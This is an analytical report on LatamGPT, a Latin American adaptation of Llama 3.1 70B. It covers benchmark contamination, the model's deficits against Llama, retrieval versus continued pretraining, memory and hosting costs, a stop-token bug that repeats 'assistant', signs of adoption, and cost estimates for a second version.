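Wikipedia is among the most common sources of training text, so all four models were probably trained on many of the facts in CHOCLO. *Context* named Wikipedia entries among the sources for Latam-GPT's corpus. A model that answers a CHOCLO question correctly may therefore have learned the answer from the same article the question came from.

The test still measures how well a model has learned what Wikipedia and Wikidata contain about Latin America, and many users would find that knowledge valuable. But it cannot show whether the books, theses and archives from the partner institutions were worth collecting. If LatamGPT's corpus included the Spanish Wikipedia, training on those articles again could explain a 1.9-point gain by itself.

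Training the model on the test questions themselves, or on close copies, would be a more serious problem. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, list this kind of contamination as an open problem for any regional test. CENIA, which made CHOCLO, also planned to use a mix of questions and answers in the last part of LatamGPT's continued pretraining. If the team used the same Wikidata network for both, LatamGPT would have trained on material very similar to the test. CENIA has not published a check that rules this out.

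Latam-GPT's low score on CHOCLO is fairly good evidence that it did not train on the test's questions and answers on a large scale. A 70-billion-parameter model that had trained on most of them would probably score well above 39.5% and lead Llama by much more than two points. A small overlap between the training data and the test remains possible.

The project could test whether its partners' texts, which only it has, teach LatamGPT something that Wikipedia does not. It could hold back some of these texts from the next training run, write questions from both the texts it used and those it held back, and compare the two scores. If LatamGPT beat Llama only on questions from the texts used in training, that would show that the partners' texts had added something.

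Wikipedia's gaps also limit the test. Wikipedia covers famous musicians much better than local crafts, and it may leave out anything that people pass on by word of mouth. A model could get much better at understanding village festivals or family recipes without scoring higher on CHOCLO.

### Why the model trails Llama on general tests

Three explanations are common: forgetting during continued pretraining, weaker instruction data and the age of the base model.

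LatamGPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct come from the same base, so the base's age cannot explain the gap between them, but it does matter for the comparison with newer models. On MMLU-ProX, LatamGPT is 37 points behind Gemma, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is 21 points behind. A little over half of LatamGPT's deficit therefore predates CENIA's work, and a project that adapted Gemma 4 would start from a much higher level.

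Araujo thinks forgetting is the most likely cause of the rest. This fits the drop from 73% to 63% on MMLU that CENIA's team saw during training. It also fits the result in mathematics, which the regional corpus covers less than Meta's data did. LatamGPT got 21.2% of the MGSM problems wrong, almost twice Llama's 11.2%.

Araujo's two posts differ in how firmly they present this explanation. *Local Knowledge at a Price* describes the deficit as a cost of continued pretraining and calls the Llama in the table the model's "base". *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* states that the comparison is with Meta's Instruct version and presents forgetting as a hypothesis. The more cautious version is right, because although LatamGPT may be 16 points below the chat model Meta built from the shared base, nobody has published a comparison with the base itself on these tests.

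Weaker instruction data would produce much the same pattern, because LatamGPT could still know the necessary facts but reason less carefully.

LatamGPT might also fail to give its answers in a form that the testing program can read. For MMLU-ProX and MGSM, the program searches the model's text for a final answer and compares it with the correct one. If, for example, it found no usable answer in 15% of LatamGPT's MMLU-ProX responses, the score of 45.8% would mean that the model got about 54% of the others right, and the gap with Llama would be half as large. The bug report about endless repetition of the word "assistant" suggests that such problems are possible. Counting the responses without a usable answer would be a quick check.

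The HeadQA result seems to support this explanation. LatamGPT ties with Llama on HeadQA but trails on the three tests that require written answers. The software Araujo used normally scores HeadQA by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, so the model does not have to write anything.

But HeadQA is weak evidence. LatamGPT, Llama and Qwen all score between 50% and 52% on it, although they are up to 32 points apart on MMLU-ProX. In this form, the test apparently does little to separate good models from weaker ones, so it may be failing to detect a loss of knowledge.

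The checkpoint between continued pretraining and SFT, which CENIA has not released, would separate the two causes. Testers would measure the base model, that checkpoint and the final model with the same questions and the same worked examples. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Main cause | Llama base | After continued pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting in continued pretraining | 57 | 44 | 46 |
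| Weak instruction data | 57 | 56 | 46 |

The final score is the same in both cases, so the released model alone cannot show which is true. If the instruction data caused the loss, a group with a modest budget could repeat the SFT and recover most of it. If the loss happened earlier, someone would have to repeat or repair that much more expensive stage.

Other projects do report results by stage. *DiaLLM* (2026), which adapts models to dialects of English, gives separate scores for the base model, after continued pretraining, after SFT, and for several versions with further preference training. It covers three models from different developers, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

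Some useful comparisons don't require CENIA's checkpoint. Anyone with enough hardware could run the Llama 3.1 70B base model on the same Spanish tests and fill in the first column of the table. Ai2's Tülu 3 70B SFT would be another good control, since it adds SFT to the same base without regional pretraining or a preference stage. If it scored close to Meta's chat model on MMLU-ProX in Spanish, modest instruction tuning would be a less likely explanation for LatamGPT's result.

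Forgetting probably explains a substantial part of the 16 points, and weaker instruction tuning very probably contributed.

Developers can avoid having to teach a model to follow instructions again by starting from Meta's chat model. According to Hugging Face's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, the Basque team behind Latxa did this for a later version, training Llama 3.1 Instruct on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. In preliminary tests, it beat the original "by a large margin" on Basque, especially in conversation, and it came third in a public comparison, behind only commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CENIA's corpus is about 70 times as large, so the same method might have damaged the chat model's abilities more. Still, trying it for a second version of Latam-GPT would take relatively few resources.

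### LatamQA, a test without a LatamGPT score

LatamQA, the question set from *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 countries. Its developers come from Chilean and French institutions, including CENIA.

The team collected articles from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and their subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, such as lists of people who went to a particular school, which left 154,000 articles. The team then labelled 500 by hand and used them to train a program that picks out culturally relevant articles. For each article the program picked out, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote a question, a correct answer and wrong alternatives.

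The questions about culture ask for specific facts. One asks in which Mexican state the *memela*, a maize dish, is traditional (Puebla). Another asks on which day of the month people in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Paraguay eat *ñoquis* (the 29th). A third asks for the old Mexico City expression for "it seems to me" ("se me hace"). The team checked 100 answers against the articles and found no invented ones.

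| Model | Latin America, in Spanish (%) | Brazil, in Portuguese (%) | Spain, in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 | 81.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-430B | 75.8 | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 65.9 | 76.0 |
| LatamGPT | not reported | not reported | not reported |

In March 2026 the table's row for LatamGPT was blank, with a note that results from the official release would follow. None seem to have appeared since. The table includes another regional model, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish and did no better than Mistral-medium, a general model. Similarly, LatamGPT scored below Gemma on Trueque.

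These scores are much higher than those on CHOCLO mainly because the questions are multiple choice. With four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% on average, and one that can rule out two options gets 50%. The scores therefore don't show that Llama 3.1 8B, with 69.2% on LatamQA, has more knowledge of the region than LatamGPT, with 39.5% on CHOCLO.

A Latam-GPT score on LatamQA would still be useful because it would not depend on a judge, would include Portuguese, and could show differences between countries. Araujo's tests were only in Spanish, although Brazil supplied more documents to the project than any other country.

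### Looking facts up instead of learning them

A later experiment with LatamQA raises the question of whether continued pretraining is a good way to supply regional facts. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, not LatamGPT, on 5,848 of LatamQA's questions. The model got 60.2% right without help and 93.4% right with retrieval, in which a program searched Wikipedia and added the five most relevant passages to the prompt.

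Retrieval thus removed about 83% of the model's errors without changing its weights. It lengthened the prompts to about 2,800 tokens each, but because the model is small, processing each one takes about as much computation as processing 120 tokens with Latam-GPT.

The team also tried a more compact method. A program turned the articles into short statements of fact, such as which country a dish comes from, and a search algorithm selected a connected group of relevant ones. A trained network condensed this group into a vector. The prompt included both this vector and the facts as text. The method scored 89.7% with less than a third as much text in the prompt. On questions about food, it scored 93.0%, against 87.4% for ordinary retrieval. Building the collection of facts cost about €72 in fees for online access to the model Mistral Small 3.2.

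The experiment strongly favours retrieval because the questions came from the same articles that the program searched, so a passage with the answer was always available. Poulenard and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can help a model rule out wrong options even if it does not contain the answer, and that the test measures culture "as Wikipedia records it". Retrieval would help much less with a question that no document in the collection covers, or with understanding slang and tone.

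Even so, the difference between the tests can hardly explain all of the gap between a gain of 33 points and LatamGPT's gain of 1.9 on CHOCLO. For looking up facts, a ministry would probably do better with a good general model and a searchable collection of regional documents. Similarly, Araujo expects newer models to overtake LatamGPT's weights quickly and thinks the corpus and question sets may be the project's more lasting contribution, partly because any model can use them through retrieval. Other models can use the corpus this way only if CENIA publishes it.

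### The project's own scores and what nobody has tested

CENIA's model card contains no test scores. Florez's slides include a chart from García and the LatamGPT team that compares seven models with 20 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The chart follows two slides about Trueque, so it probably shows results on that test. The only score written on the chart is 0.51, and it is unclear which model it belongs to. If it is LatamGPT's, it is about three points below the 54.2% that Araujo measured, but with 500 questions that difference could easily be chance. The chart's footnote mentions Gemma 3, so the team apparently compared its model with an older generation of models than Araujo did.

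No later independent evaluation seems to have repeated or extended Araujo's. In July 2026, Daniel and colleagues proposed LatamBoard, a shared site for regional tests. They mention LatamGPT as an example of a model that could be compared there with DeepSeek and GPT, but they report no scores.

They propose testing models on particular tasks, such as extracting information from medical records in Chilean Spanish, with a practising clinician deciding what counts as correct. CHOCLO, Trueque and LatamQA mostly test whether a model knows facts about the region. A court that wants summaries of its files, or a company that wants to answer customers' messages, would learn little from them about how well LatamGPT does those tasks.

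Nobody has published a test of how the model writes, either. The model card lists better coverage of local expressions and ways of speaking as one of the main aims, but a model can correctly interpret "nos vemos" as used in Buenos Aires and still write in the textbook Spanish of Madrid. *DiaLLM* evaluates the two abilities separately for English, using ordinary tests for understanding and having native or near-native speakers compare the models' writing without knowing which model produced it. The same method would work for LatamGPT and Llama, with readers from several countries judging answers in their own variety of Spanish or Portuguese.

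## Running the model and planning a second version, June to December 2026

LatamGPT 1.0 is free to download, but it needs more memory than most ministries or university departments have in any one machine. Users without a suitable server can compress the model or run it on someone else's computers.

### How much memory the model needs

Every new token passes through all 80 layers, so the weights have to stay in memory while the model generates text. At 16 bits per weight they take up about 141 gigabytes, so the model card on Hugging Face recommends several high-memory GPUs.

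Quantization reduces the total by storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method takes a small group of weights, finds the largest and rounds the others to evenly spaced steps. If the largest is 0.07, the steps are 0.01 apart and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.0006 apart and the same weight becomes 0.0231. The weights take up about 71 gigabytes at 8 bits or 35 at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are closer to 40 gigabytes because they also contain the step size for each group.

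Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm, but rounding to 4 bits can make the answers noticeably worse. Nobody seems to have published test scores for a compressed LatamGPT. The uncompressed model leads Meta's chat model on CHOCLO by only 1.9 points, so anyone who chooses LatamGPT for its regional knowledge should check that a 4-bit version keeps that lead.

The stored keys and values also take up about 320 kilobytes of memory per token at 16 bits. A text of 32,768 tokens adds 10.7 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 tokens adds 43.

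The table gives the number of processors needed for one text of 32,768 tokens, with a tenth of each processor's memory left free as working space.

| Bits per weight | Weights plus text (GB) | H200 (141 GB) | H100 or A100 (80 GB) | Gaming card (24 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 152 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 81 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In practice, a setup that needs three processors often uses four, because software that splits every layer between processors usually needs a number of processors that divides evenly into the model's eight key-value heads.

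Simultaneous users can share one copy of the model's weights, but each needs separate memory for their text. At 16 bits, two H200s have room for about ten texts of 32,768 tokens, or more than 80 conversations of 4,096 tokens.

Memory also limits speed, because the processor must read all the weights to produce each token. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so with 8-bit weights it can write at most 68 tokens, or about 50 words, per second for a single user. A desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory can hold the 4-bit weights, but it might read only 80 gigabytes per second. It would then write about two tokens per second and take more than two minutes to finish a 300-token answer.

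### What a university or ministry can do without a cluster

A university group can study the model without owning a cluster. Renting two H200s for an eight-hour day costs $64 to $160, at the same $4 to $10 per processor-hour used above for the training costs. A workstation with three or four gaming cards could run a 4-bit version permanently.

Adapting the model to a specialized task by adjusting all its weights takes about eight times as much memory as running it at 16 bits. Keeping the weights fixed at 4 bits and training small LoRA modules takes less memory, and one 80-gigabyte processor can be enough if the texts are short.

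A permanent service would cost a ministry more. One H200 running the model with 8-bit weights costs $2,900 to $7,300 a month if it runs day and night, or $700 to $1,800 if it runs only in office hours. The ministry would also have to pay for staff, security and a spare machine. Some cloud companies rent H200s only in servers of eight, which makes a small service much more expensive unless several institutions share it.

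Sharing computing resources makes sense in Latin America because the region has so few processors. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) puts Mexico's share of the GPUs identified in Latin America at only 2%, although about a fifth of the region's people live there. The article describes efforts to build shared infrastructure and agree on common rules for using data.

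### Hosted access

Users can also pay a company that hosts the model. Featherless offers it with 8-bit weights (*latam-gpt/Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, 2026). Each request uses four units of a customer's allowance for simultaneous requests. Featherless sells monthly subscriptions instead of charging by the token. In 2025 its cheapest plan for models of this size cost about $25 a month and included four units, enough for one request at a time.

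That is a cheap way to try the model, but a public service needs to handle more than one request at a time. A ministry would also have to decide whether it may send citizens' data to a foreign company. A team that needs the original 16-bit weights has to rent its own processors.

CENIA does not seem to offer the public a chat service based on version 1.0. The project's chat site, Copuchat, collected the questions for Trueque, but whether Copuchat runs the released model is unclear. TeleSemana reported that Latam-GPT was already running on Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2026 but did not mention public access.

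The LatamGPT page listed no smaller chat version in late July. An official model with 8 billion parameters would take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and run on a single gaming graphics card. It could store fewer rare facts, but far more schools and town halls could use it.

### The "assistant" loop

Soon after the release, users reported that the model repeated the word "assistant" endlessly when they called it through an API. The most likely cause is a wrong list of stop tokens.

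Llama 3.1 has one special token for the end of a text and another for the end of a message in a conversation. A base model needs only the first, but a chat model normally writes the second after each answer. The program that runs the model has a list of tokens at which it should stop. CENIA started from a base model, so its settings, or those of a server, may have included only the end-of-text token. A question about the capital of Peru would then go as follows:

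1. The model writes "Lima" and the end-of-message token.
2. That token is not on the stop list, so the program keeps generating.
3. In the chat format a new header comes after a finished message, so the model writes one. It consists of an opening token, the word "assistant" and a closing token.
4. The model has nothing to add and ends the new message immediately, which leads back to step 2.

The loop runs until the answer reaches its maximum length. With the special tokens hidden, the user sees "Lima" and then a long column of the word "assistant".

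A mistake in the chat template can produce a similar symptom. The template should end the prompt with the header of the model's message, so that the model starts with the answer. The example code on Hugging Face includes a setting for this. If a program leaves the header out, the model may write it first, so that "assistant" appears before "Lima". This would explain one stray word but not a loop.

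Both explanations are consistent with the fault appearing through an API, because a server may use its own settings instead of those included in the download.

There is no confirmation that the project fixed the fault. One user's Hugging Face profile shows activity in the discussion around mid-June, and a project member also took part that month. In late July the LatamGPT page still gave 8 June as the date of the model's last update, so the project had not corrected the published files in the weeks after that discussion, though it may have told users which settings to change. Users who see the loop can add the end-of-message token to the stop list and set a maximum answer length.

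### Evidence of use

The LatamGPT page showed 891 downloads for the model in the month to late July 2026, and 41 likes. Wayra, a much smaller model that runs on almost any computer and has uses beyond Latin American topics, had about 1,980 downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain small files, such as the configuration file, rather than separate people. A server that fetches the model at every restart can add dozens of downloads, and a visitor can add one without fetching the 141 gigabytes of weights. But a university may download the model once and give a thousand students access, and requests to a host such as Featherless do not add to the count. The 891 downloads show some technical interest in the second month, but not whether anyone relied on the model for regular work.

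Derived models are another possible sign of adoption, but there is little evidence of them so far. The StudioRose95 repository on Hugging Face, which carries LatamGPT's model card, had 13 downloads in a month. Its name, "aaaaaaaaaaaaa", suggests a test upload, and its card describes no further training. Hugging Face lists its base model as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B instead of LatamGPT, so an automatic count of LatamGPT's descendants would miss it, and may miss others like it.

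Named deployments are just as scarce. Digevo, a Chilean firm building a service for airlines, is still the main commercial example, and no public source confirms that the service has opened. In October 2026, TeleSemana reported that CENIA and Microsoft planned case studies in education, public services and health. CENIA would probably have named an existing project if any of these uses were already well established.

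People in the region use AI mostly through other systems. TeleSemana cites a Microsoft estimate that 24% of Chile's working-age population, roughly three million people, used AI in the second quarter of 2026. LatamGPT was available for only the last month of that quarter.

The Chilean state could be one of Latam-GPT's largest users, but in November 2026 the country's science ministry, which had helped the project find funding, signed a memorandum with OpenAI. OpenAI announced it on 17 November as a partnership to support the use of AI in public administration. According to GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), the ministry and the company will explore using ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the programming tool Codex, advanced models, and tools for cybersecurity and health.

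The memorandum sets no minimum purchases and leaves any contracts to separate agreements. The first stage is free, and public bodies will pay if they decide to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). Ministries can therefore still choose LatamGPT. But the plan includes training for civil servants, and people tend to keep using the tools they learned on. The memorandum also covers health, education and public services, the same fields as CENIA's planned case studies.

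### Plans for a second version

CENIA's new director, Pablo Barceló, wants to produce a new version of Latam-GPT, Zecchetto (2026) reported on 30 October in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*. The article also described plans for a network of regional centres that would share AI capacity and for GPU servers at the innovation centre of Chile's Catholic University. The new version's size, base model and release date remain unclear, as does the number of processors in the new servers.

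Microsoft's $250,000 in credits is the only new computing budget with a published amount. TeleSemana reported that the credits must cover running the model as well as other computing, and that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will help draw up the technical plan. Keeping two H200s running for the four months until the credits expire would use $23,000 to $58,000, leaving about $190,000 to $230,000 for training and experiments.

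The table applies the training rule C = 6 × N × D to several possible projects, at 40% utilization and $4 to $10 per processor-hour. The first row assumes about 3.2 billion tokens of instruction data, as in the Portuguese project AMALIA. The other rows use the full 297-billion-token corpus.

| Possible project | H200-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model | 950 | $4,000 to $10,000 |
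| Continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model | 10,000 | $40,000 to $100,000 |
| Continued pretraining of a 31-billion-parameter model | 39,000 | $155,000 to $390,000 |
| Continued pretraining of another 70-billion-parameter model | 88,000 | $350,000 to $880,000 |

The credits could easily pay for better instruction tuning or for training a small model. They could cover a 31-billion-parameter model only at the lower prices. Training another model of the current size would require a second source of funds or the unfinished Tarapacá cluster. These estimates assume a single successful run, and trial runs would cost extra.

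A newer model of about 31 billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 4, looks like the most attractive base for the second version. Gemma scores far higher than LatamGPT on general tests and on Trueque. Its 16-bit weights would take up 62 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte processor, making the second version much easier to run than the first. But Gemma scores 8.2 points lower than LatamGPT on CHOCLO, and a smaller model may be able to store fewer of the corpus's rarer facts. The first version's training probably damaged Llama's general abilities, and CENIA would need to avoid doing the same to Gemma's.

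The servers for the Catholic University could help with the smaller jobs. If they amounted to eight H200s, they could complete a new fine-tuning run in about five days, but continued pretraining of a 31-billion-parameter model would take more than six months.
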